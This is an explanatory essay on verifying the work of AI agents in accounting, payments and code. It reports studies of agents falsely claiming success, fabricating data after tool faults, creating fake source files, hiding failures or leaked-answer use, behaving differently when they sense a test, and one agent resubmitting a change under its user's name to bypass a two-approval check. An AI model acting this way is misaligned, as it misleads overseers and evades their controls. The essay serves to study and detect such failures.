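# Outcome feedback for AI agents that work in ledgers, filings and code

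## What counts as success when the work is all records

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to complete tasks. Agents now post accounting entries, submit filings, settle customer requests and merge code changes. In this work, the agent reads some records, writes others and reports that it has finished, but nothing physical shows whether the work succeeded. Outcome feedback is information about the effects of the work, as opposed to what the agent reported. People who run agents need it to decide which tasks to hand over, which results to check, and how to score or train the agents.

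A company buys 40 office chairs at $120 each. In March the supplier delivers them and sends invoice INV-2207 for $4,800. An agent enters the invoice in the company's accounts, sends a payment instruction to the bank, and writes "paid" to the finance manager. The manager is the *overseer*, the person, team or organisation answerable for the agent's work. The message "paid" is a *completion claim*, a statement by the agent, in words or in a status field, that the task is complete. The *recorded state* is what the accounting database contains after the agent has acted. The *outcome* is what the company wanted from the task, which is for the right supplier to receive $4,800, once, for chairs that arrived.

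*Ground truth* is the best available determination of the outcome, and people judge claims and checks against it. For the chairs, a clerk might establish it in half an hour with the order, the delivery note and the bank statement, but few companies can spend that long on every invoice. Until someone establishes the ground truth, the overseer has to rely on a *proxy*, an early, measurable signal that stands in for the outcome, such as the absence of a complaint from the supplier.

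Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses "outcome" differently, to mean the final state of the test environment, such as whether a flight reservation exists in its database. In the terms above, that is the recorded state. The recorded state and the real-world result are the same in a test with invented passengers, since no flight ever leaves, but they can differ in the chairs example.

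### From "paid" to a supplier paid once

Four different things can be true of the chair invoice, and each has its own evidence.

| Level | In the example | Who produces the evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent writes "paid" | The agent | The accounts contain no such payment |
| Ledger entry | The accounts list INV-2207 as paid, $4,800 | The agent, through the accounting software | The bank never executed the payment |
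| Acceptance by another party | The bank executes the payment | The bank | The money went to a stranger, or went twice |
| Outcome | The right supplier has $4,800, once, for 40 chairs received | Whoever takes the trouble to look | Nothing, for this task |

The simplest failure is when an agent claims to have done something that the records don't show. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an engineering article from the software company Salesforce, describes an agent that tells a customer "I have processed your refund" when it never called the refund tool. The customer leaves satisfied, but the invoice stays open. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this mismatch between claim and recorded state *false success*. Its frequency varies widely between models.

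An entry can also exist and be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives a success condition, C(S′), for an agent that records invoices, where S′ is the state of the world after the agent acts. C(S′) equals 1 if the invoice row exists and its invoice number and amount match those in the agent's instruction, and 0 otherwise. A check only for the row's existence would pass an entry with the wrong amount, such as $480 for the chairs.

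Even a correct entry is only the company's own note about an event at a bank. The bank may reject the instruction because the supplier has closed the account, and the ledger will show the invoice as paid until somebody corrects it. A payment can also go through but appear to fail. Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. If the bank executes the payment but the network loses the reply, the agent sees an error, tries again and pays twice.

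Older software causes similar problems. *Continuous Monitoring* (Ali, 2026), a memo from the city auditor's office in Richmond, Virginia, describes three duplicate payments totaling $9,680.11 that the city voided before they cleared the bank. The payment system reissued them the same day because it could not cancel invoices whose purchase orders had been permanently closed. Finance staff had not known about this limitation.

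The bank's acceptance is better evidence than the ledger entry because the agent cannot create it. But the bank does not check everything the company wants to know. A payment order usually carries both a name and an account number. The New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (2025), a section of the state's commercial code, covers orders where the two belong to different people. The receiving bank may rely on the number unless it knows of the conflict, and it has no duty to compare the two. An agent that copies the right name and the wrong account number can therefore get a genuine confirmation for a payment that went to a stranger. Whether the company can recover the money then depends on the law of mistake and restitution.

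American law already defines failure at the last level. The U.S. Code's *Title 31* classes a payment of federal money as an "improper payment" if it is in the wrong amount, goes to an ineligible recipient, duplicates another payment, or is for goods that never arrived (with exceptions that other laws authorise).

A duplicate payment can satisfy every earlier level. In April the supplier's new billing software sends the chair invoice again, this time as INV2207, without the hyphen. The purchase never had a purchase order, so the accounting software can't match the invoice against one. The agent finds no earlier invoice under the new number, so it enters this one, pays it and writes "paid", which is true. The entry matches the invoice in number and amount, so each payment, taken separately, meets Mansoor and colleagues' condition. The bank sends the money to the right supplier both times.

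Accounting software stops only the most obvious duplicate invoices. According to Oracle's *Identifying Duplicate Invoices*, a page from an older manual, the company's payables program refuses a second invoice with exactly the same number from the same supplier. It can still accept abc123 after ABC123, or the same invoice under a second supplier name. Double-entry bookkeeping does not catch the duplicate either, because the books still balance. The second invoice adds $4,800 to both furniture and the amount the company owes, and the payment then subtracts $4,800 from both the debt and the bank balance. In December, someone counting the furniture for the year-end accounts finds 40 chairs, although the asset register lists 80.

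Richmond's figures suggest that such cases are ordinary. Ali reports that a search of the city's payments for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 found 50 duplicates worth $5.76 million. A single wire transfer accounted for $5.09 million of that. The city had recovered most of the money before the review, but nobody had noticed 27 of the 50 duplicates. Those 27 averaged about $5,600, close to the price of the chairs. About 26% of the duplicates had no purchase order. In Scotland, where a national exercise cross-checks the data of public bodies, Audit Scotland (2026) lists duplicate payments among the largest sources of savings and extra income since 2024.

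### Records that make something so

How much an overseer can learn from reading a record depends on what the record does. A stock count describes the stock without changing it. If there are 40 chairs and the person counting writes 41, rereading the count sheet won't reveal the error.

A land register works differently. Under section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, which applies in England and Wales, if someone is registered as the owner of a legal estate that would not otherwise be theirs, the estate is "deemed to be vested in him as a result of the registration". According to *Part 6* of the official notes to the Act, the legal estate passes to the registered person even when the registration rests on a forged transfer.

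The philosopher Barry Smith has built a general theory around such records. *Document Acts* (Smith, 2014) studies what people do with documents beyond storing information. An IOU creates an obligation to pay, a statute of incorporation creates a corporation, and a divorce decree ends a marriage. *How to Do Things with Documents* (Smith, 2012) develops the economist Hernando de Soto's proposal that many parts of social life exist because paper or digital documents support them.

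How much an overseer can learn by checking a record depends largely on whether the record establishes a fact or only describes one. When an agent's task is to register a transfer of ownership, checking the register afterwards nearly settles who owns the land. When the task is to update a stock table, checking the table shows only that the agent entered a number. The ledger entry "paid" is like the stock table because it describes a payment that may or may not have gone through at a bank.

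Many tasks mix the two. Adding a code change to the repository makes it part of the product but doesn't ensure that it fixes the fault. A delivery note, one of Smith's examples, guides the driver, and the recipient then signs it to attest that the goods came, which counts as an attestation even if nobody opened the boxes.

Even a register that creates ownership has limits as evidence. Under the Act, the estate does not pass until every other registration requirement has been met. *Land registration in retrospect*, Colby's legal note in the Estates Gazette, points out that registered titles are not indefeasible, because courts can rectify the register and restore the priority of an interest wrongly removed from it. A more basic limit is that the register settles who owns the land, and that may not be the person who ought to own it. If an agent registers the wrong buyer, that buyer becomes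 the owner for the time being, and a check of the agent's report against the register will pass. This mistake does more damage than a wrong stock figure because it changes someone's rights.

### Why feedback is weak

Failures in physical work are often visible. *RUIBench* (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex control robots, and the agents often claimed success after failing. A fresh judge, looking only at the final camera frames the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The second chair payment leaves no such visible evidence, because its ledger entry looks exactly like a correct one.

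Often the agent also writes the evidence that its work succeeded. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by agents on computer tasks. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and each time it stated that every requirement had passed verification. The agents could not see the test that would decide their success, so each had to invent its own and then cited the result. In three cases the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a defect in its own testing code.

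*SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an accounting task in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 entered an expense bill for $10,350. At step 124 of 210, the agent noticed that the bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the task failed verification. An overseer who read only the closing message would have had no reason to check the bill.

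A wrong entry usually raises no error, because software checks whether an entry is well formed but has no access to the facts behind it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* sorted the failures of 12 models on 507 simulated business tasks. On average, 12.1% of failed runs involved a change that raised no error but applied the wrong record, policy, value or side effect. Most failed runs (77.5%) involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Those errors appear in the run's log, but they help an overseer only if someone reads it.

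The harm from an error tends to fall on someone else, and to appear late. In Microsoft's opening example, an agent confirms a request for a quiet hotel room but leaves the request field empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. In Richmond, Public Utilities made a duplicate payment of $22,841.28 to a supplier that served several city departments, and the supplier credited it against an invoice for the Department of Information Technology. Public Utilities did not know it had paid twice until the auditors asked. For some filings and decisions, the delay is months or years.

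This also biases the feedback that does arrive. A supplier who hasn't been paid will call within weeks, but one who was paid $9,600 for $4,800 worth of chairs has less reason to. An overseer who relies on complaints to find errors will learn about missed payments but few double payments.

### Basic measures

The *error rate* is the share of completed pieces of work whose outcome is wrong. If an agent makes 10,000 payments and 100 are wrong, the error rate is 1%. A detector, which may be a rule, a person or another model, flags suspicious payments. Its *detection rate* is the share of wrong payments that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct payments that it flags. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 90 wrong payments and 495 correct ones. Although both rates look good, only about 15% of the flagged payments are wrong, because correct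 payments are so much more common.

These rates are easy to confuse when the data come from a targeted search. The Richmond auditors' criteria picked out 5,249 invoices from the city's records. The auditors followed up 204 of these and found the 50 duplicates, but could not decide whether another 17 were duplicates. About a quarter of the invoices they followed up were duplicates, but that is not the city's error rate, because the auditors were looking where duplicates were likely. The figures don't give a detection rate either, because they don't show how many duplicates the criteria missed. Ali notes that there may be more duplicates.

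A random sample avoids the first problem but leaves some uncertainty. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. The usual 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If an overseer checks 200 random payments and finds 4 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2% and the interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 5%. If the overseer checks 2,000 and finds 40 wrong, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to about 1.5% to 2.7%.

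Many detectors give each piece of work a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and the overseer chooses the threshold above which to investigate. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not measure the reviewer's workload. A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 may send a reviewer ten false alarms a day or a thousand, depending on the threshold and the number of payments it checks.

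## How agents come to report success after failing

An agent may falsely report success by mistake or to conceal a failure. A mistaken agent has seen nothing that contradicts its report. For example, before paying for the chairs, it might search the ledger for earlier payments to the supplier, receive only the first page of results, and conclude that there were none. An agent that conceals a failure has seen that the task failed, but omits or denies this in its report. The overseer may read the same word, "paid", in both cases. The remedies differ because complete search results would have prevented the mistake but wouldn't prevent concealment, since the agent already knows that the task failed.

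Guesses fall somewhere in between. An agent that writes "verified" without checking isn't hiding a known failure, but its log shows that it ran no check.

### Partial data that looks complete

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do when a tool fails. They set up a small working computer system with files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and wrote 30 tasks for it. Each task has a known right answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails. Software between the agent and its tools then made one chosen tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a permission error, refuse access outright. Others, such as a locked database, clear on about half of retries. A "partial success" fault returns a shortened result that looks normal.

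Four models attempted each task three times under every fault that could apply to it, for 2,100 runs in total. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the right one. It marked the answer correct, an honest failure if the agent gave no result or said the data was unavailable, or a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

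| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success (shortened data) | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The tool had returned half of the rows, and the agent added them correctly. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication, but by the definition above it is an error, because the agent invented nothing. Their fabrication rate therefore includes errors as well as fabrications.

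Fabrication also varied by model, occurring in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4 and 25.9% with the small Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of what it will report when it fails.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. Their best evidence is an experiment that interfered with the same call each time and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned shortened data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

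The evidence from retries is weaker. Agents that repeated a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. But a shortened result does not look like a failed call, so all the runs with shortened data fall into the low-retry group. When access was refused, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%, so most of it comes from something else.

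Other experiments make the same distinction. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses "loud" for faults that an agent can read in an error message and "quiet" for those it has to infer, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 12 kinds of fault, with ten tests of each kind. On average, they passed 9.2 of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only about 4.8 when it returned bad data.

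### What a monitor can catch

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to their agents. Once an error appeared in a run, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviewed every further step and could send the agent corrections up to five times. A second check, done mostly by ordinary code, searched the tool outputs for the main figures in the final answer. If the task asked for a sum, an average or a count, the check also recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

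With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor added an average of 6.4 calls per run to the stronger model, for agents that themselves took about 11 steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and fabrications by 6.9 points. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

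The monitor helped least with shortened data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after an error message, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never activated. Recalculation doesn't help either, because if the agent received only half the rows, adding them up again gives the same wrong total. To catch the $32,000 total, a checker would need information from outside the agent's data, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

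Telling the agents never to invent a value had a similar limit. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with shortened data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected, and reasoning in writing seems to help it detect one. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without first reasoning in words, the share of correct answers stayed the same but fabrication rose to 25.6%.

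### Actions that fail or only seem to succeed

When an agent changes a record, it usually relies on the software's reply to learn whether the change worked. *When Tools Lie* (2026), an engineering article on tianpan.co, lists ways that reply can be wrong. A server may accept a request, queue it and return the standard success code even though the program that processes the queue has crashed. A reply marked as successful may contain an error message in a field that the agent's software never passes on to the agent. A combined action, such as creating an invoice and emailing it, may stop halfway.

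An agent that never reads the record back will report all of these as done. Reading back can also mislead an agent, because many systems keep several copies of a database and update them at slightly different times. An agent that writes to one copy and reads from another may find the old value, decide that the change failed and make it again, which can also result in paying a supplier twice.

In other cases, the agent gets a clear sign of failure and carries on. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it change the billing databases. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000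 paid API calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

Churchill mentions no false claim of success in this case. The failure was discovered within an hour because it was expensive and interfered with other work. If the agent had given up after the first error and written "reconciled", the failure would have cost almost nothing that day, but the ledger would still have been wrong.

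### Guesses stated as facts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes figures from real use. A system card describes a developer's tests of a model and the model's known faults. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff and had a Claude model search the transcripts for clear mistakes. In 41 uses (4.6%), the agent stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in 3 it invented details it never observed.

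The card describes a case of each kind.

| What the agent claimed | What was true | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new software release was healthy, with "no error signal at all" | It had searched for one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type piled up | The agent admitted the mistake after the incident had come to light | More than an hour after the release |
| A rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end" | It had run only static checks and never the report itself | The user, whose first run failed | Immediately |
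| Customers' login credentials could get mixed up, according to a test | The test session contained no activity | The user, who doubted the finding | About 60 turns later in the conversation |

All three checks would have taken little effort. The release case also shows how a guess can pass from one agent to another. While reviewing the incident, the agent blamed the incident for another error that a helper agent had reported. The user thought this was odd and asked if the agent was sure. The alert for that error had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release took effect, so the release could not have caused it.

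The counts are probably too low because the search covered only transcripts and would miss a false report that left no trace in the conversation. Anthropic's staff are engineers who run the code they receive and question odd results, which helps make false reports visible in transcripts. A user in an accounts department may have no quick way to check an agent's claim that something was paid.

Anthropic also directly tested for guessing, using 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it had no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 invented the tool's output in about 13% of cases, compared with 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5's tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline, which gave it more right answers on factual questions but also more invented ones when it lacked what it needed.

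### When "done" ends the run

In many agent systems, the surrounding software stops the run when the agent claims to have finished, so a false claim both misleads the overseer and prevents the agent from finishing the job. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example from a simulated telephone company. The agent had to raise a customer's connection speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It declared the task complete when the measured speed was 27.5, and the run ended.

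Wang and colleagues had models label each message to the customer with the stage the task had reached: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They compared the labels with the actual state of the simulated system. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time partway through. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels understated progress by naming a stage the task had already passed, and 10% to 18% marked the task as completed too early. Some newer models are even more cautious. GPT-6 Astra labelled every partly finished task correctly, but only 48% of the finished ones.

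This caution depends on the situation. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. The step was still undone, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The researchers made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The agents may have used "completed" to mean "nothing left for me to do". An agent that sends an invoice to a colleague for approval and then writes "done" may mean the same thing, even though the supplier has not been paid.

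Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of ending a run. In one, the agent had to write a marker stating its progress, and the software acted on it. In the other, the software ended the run when the agent replied without calling a tool. Eight models completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with the marker (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). In the marker group, only 1.6% of runs ended because the agent claimed completion prematurely, while 22.7% ended because it left the marker out. Only this group received instructions about reporting, which may have caused some of the difference. The second method also depends on the agent's behaviour, because an agent can stop calling tools before the work is finished.

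### Concealing a known failure

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents hide failures from the people they work for. They define "upward deception" as giving a final report R that looks more successful than the run τ, the sequence of steps the agent took towards a goal g. They write this as Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where Φ measures apparent success at the goal. Their informal definition adds that the agent conceals its failure.

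They gave 11 models 200 simple tasks, each with an obstacle that an honest agent should mention. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers as if the file supported the answer | 76.4% |
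| The right file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the similar file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The download tool is missing | Does not report the failure | 72.1% |
| | Creates a fake file | 22.3% |
| The document does not exist online | Does not report the failure | 60.7% |
| | Creates a fake file | 45.0% |

In the last setting, an agent would fail to find a government white paper, write one itself, save it under the requested name and then analyse it as if it were the real source. The user received a finished report and a file that seemed to back it up.

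Some of these rates are better evidence of concealment than others. The highest, 76.4%, comes from the tasks with an irrelevant file, where an agent may have made an honest mistake about what the file supported. The fake files are harder to explain as mistakes, because the agent had to write the document itself and then treat it as a download. The rates for fake files, 22.3% and 45.0%, are therefore the better estimates of concealment, although a model might have thought the user wanted a reconstructed document.

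The form of the report affects how often an agent admits failure. When Guo and colleagues required a fixed output format, one DeepSeek model failed to report its failure in 87.5% of cases, against 47.5% without the format. Giving agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Explicit instructions to be honest cut the rate by about half or slightly more for the three models that received them, leaving it between 25% and 50%. An overseer who gives an agent a form should at least include a field for "could not complete".

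Newer models do better on a related test by Anthropic. It gives a model a transcript of coding work with obvious signs of failure, such as tests that do not pass, and asks for a summary. Some requests first praise the work. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, so the test measures how a model responds to temptation, not how often its summaries are dishonest in normal use. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other versions.

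The sample of 886 uses also includes a case in which a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Following a note it had earlier saved in its memory, the agent tried to resubmit the change under the user's name so that one approval would be enough. A permission check blocked the attempt. The false statement was in the author field, so an overseer who read only the agent's messages might have missed it.

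### Telling error from concealment

The agent's log is the obvious place to start because it contains every reply the agent received from its tools. If no reply showed a problem, as with the $32,000 total, the false report was an error. If a reply contained an error message, the agent had the information, but this does not prove concealment because an agent can lose track of a detail during a long task. The *SaaS-Bench* agent noticed a wrong date on a bill and still claimed success, and its log does not show whether it forgot the mistake or chose to leave it out.

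An agent's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it had forgotten a failure when it reported success. Guo and colleagues show a run in which the agent reasoned that it could not find the file and would create the content itself, then told the user that both tasks had finished successfully. If the reasoning doesn't mention the failure, that is weaker evidence, partly because training can change what a model writes in its reasoning. The agent's later actions may be better evidence, because forgetting can explain why a report omits a failure but not why the agent made a fake file.

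An overseer can also ask the model directly about what it left out. In another of Anthropic's tests, models solved problems on the company's internal systems, where the researchers had made it easy to come across leaked answers. When asked directly in a follow-up message, the models admitted seeing a leak in the vast majority of cases. But even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen one. An admission shows that the model still had access to the information, but not why it left it out.

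Experiments can help explain why agents do this by changing what they stand to lose. When Anthropic's instructions described using leaked answers as "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention in their final explanation that they had used them. Forgetfulness doesn't easily explain this, because the warning should have made the leak more memorable. The effect of the failure-reporting tool in Guo and colleagues' study suggests a more innocent cause, since many agents had recognised the failure and reported it once they had an obvious place to do so.

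Both kinds of experiment rely on models behaving the same way in tests as at work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal activity. A judge model found that in 43% of the audit transcripts, Mythos had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. A good honesty score in a test may therefore overstate how honest a model would be in an accounts department, and nobody has published by how much.

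Incidents from outside such tests are fewer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection, and in 5 it did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The list is far from a random sample, since 18 of the cases come from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards. An agent that erased its logs would also be less likely to appear on the list.

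## Checking the records an agent leaves behind

An overseer can find out that an agent's report is false without knowing why the agent made it. If the task was to change a record, the overseer can check the record. This is easiest in a test, because the people who built the test know what the record should contain at the end.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a test environment for agents that do office work. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the test runs in four steps.

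1. Fix the starting records. The guest's booking has an empty list of special requests, and a support ticket about the room is open.
2. Restrict how the records can change. The agent can change them only through the tools the test provides. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy, so nothing left over from an earlier attempt affects the result.
3. Let the agent act. A language model plays the guest and gives the booking reference and the exact preference only if the agent asks.
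4. Compare the final records with the required ones. The booking must list a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. The ticket must have the status "solved" and a code for a completed modification.

In the last step, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from all the contents of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct database. If the agent tells the guest that it has added the request but the list is still empty, the hashes differ and the run fails. The hashes also differ if the agent has altered somebody else's booking.

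The order of the agent's steps doesn't matter. The agent can read the ticket before the booking, or repeat a failed lookup, and still pass. The agent must also tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. This leaves no trace in the database, so a second language model answers a single yes-or-no question about the agent's reply.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the ThinkingBox paper, defines the verdict on a run as V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where each check cᵢ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A single failed check therefore fails the whole run, so an agent that updates the booking but not the ticket gets no partial credit.

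### Twenty attempts at each task

ThinkingBox-Bench is a set of 507 such tasks from five invented organisations: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm. Microsoft first ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 did best, but its score depends on the measure.

| Measure | Definition | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Share of all runs that succeed | 65.36% |
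| pass@20 | Share of tasks with at least one success in 20 runs | 91.12% (462 of 507) |
| pass^20 | Share of tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs | 25.25% (128 of 507) |

Over 20 runs of each task, GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks every time, failed 45 every time and had mixed results on the other 334. If every run had the same 65.36% chance of success, the model would pass all 20 runs on only about 0.02% of tasks. The actual figure is about 25%, because some tasks are reliably easy for the model and others are nearly always too hard.

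Pass@20 is a poor guide to how well an agent will perform at work. It counts a task as solved if at least one of 20 attempts succeeds, but somebody still has to recognise which one, and the failed attempts may have sent refunds or cancelled bookings. An overseer who gives an agent the same kind of request every day needs it to succeed every time, which pass^20 measures.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for any number of attempts k in *τ-bench*. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that all k runs drawn at random from those n succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For a task with 15 successes in 20 runs and k = 2, the first formula gives 55% and the second 95%. The average of the first over all tasks is pass^k, and the average of the second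 is pass@k.

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.62% for the same GPT-5.4 runs because they use a different formula, (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of successes in 20 runs. A task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 under their formula and as zero under the stricter one. The number of tasks that passed every time is easier to compare between models, and Li and colleagues also give it for newer models.

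| Model | pass@1 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate is within the margin of error of GPT-5.4's, but it had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeds less often on average than GPT-5.4 but is more predictable, since its result varied on only 129 tasks. An overseer who had tested it could give it the tasks it always passes and keep the rest. The result of one Kimi-K3 run is a poor guide to the result of the next. These figures measure consistency on the same request with small changes in the guest's wording, so an agent may be less consistent across different customers.

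### What the failed runs looked like

Microsoft classified 77.5% of the failed runs as tool errors and 12.1% as wrong changes. In another 7.9%, the agent's answer was incomplete, contradictory or premature, and in the remaining 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never tried to make the required change.

The share of failures labelled as tool errors depends partly on the order in which the labels are checked. Li and colleagues explain that each run gets the first label that fits, and tool errors come first. A run in which the agent failed to recover from an error and later changed the wrong record therefore counts only as a tool error. This label covers 96% of failures for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra.

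In one of these runs, an employee of the invented bank who had been promoted asked for permission to edit records in an internal system that he could only read. The agent tried to grant it, but the software refused because he already had access to that system. The agent then told him that it had updated his access. It should have removed the old permission first, then granted the new one and documented the change in a ticket. The check found 12 access records instead of 13, and five tickets instead of six.

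Less thorough checks would have missed most of the failures. Li and colleagues applied simpler tests to 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.9% of the runs, the agent made at least one call to a tool that changes records and then finished with an ordinary closing message, so an overseer who checked only for those two things would have accepted them. In 67.2%, the last tool reply also contained no error.

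The database comparison also showed what was wrong in the failed runs. A field had the wrong value in 77.6% of them, something required was missing in 25.4%, and the agent had left a change that nobody asked for in 43.3%.

### How τ²-bench and AppWorld decide who succeeded

Much of the research on false reports of success uses two other benchmarks, τ²-bench and AppWorld. Both get their ground truth from the final state of a database, but in slightly different ways.

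τ²-bench grew out of Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, in which agents serve the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the company's policy allowed only one correct final database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will choose whichever saves more money if she can do only one. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if its messages contain two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, because she wanted to know the saving either way. Removing ambiguities took many trial runs, more than 40 for each shop task.

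*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode. There may be several ways to restore the connection, so these tasks have no single correct database. Each is graded only by conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's service is connected. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, each with a known repair and a condition that shows whether the repair worked. A program confirmed that each task could be solved and stayed unsolved until every repair was complete.

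AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo, and the agent operates them by writing code. *ProST* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 750 tasks, which need about ten calls to the apps on average. People wrote conditions for each task, and the final database must meet all of them. Such conditions can accept several correct solutions and still reject changes the user did not want.

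### Live systems without an answer key

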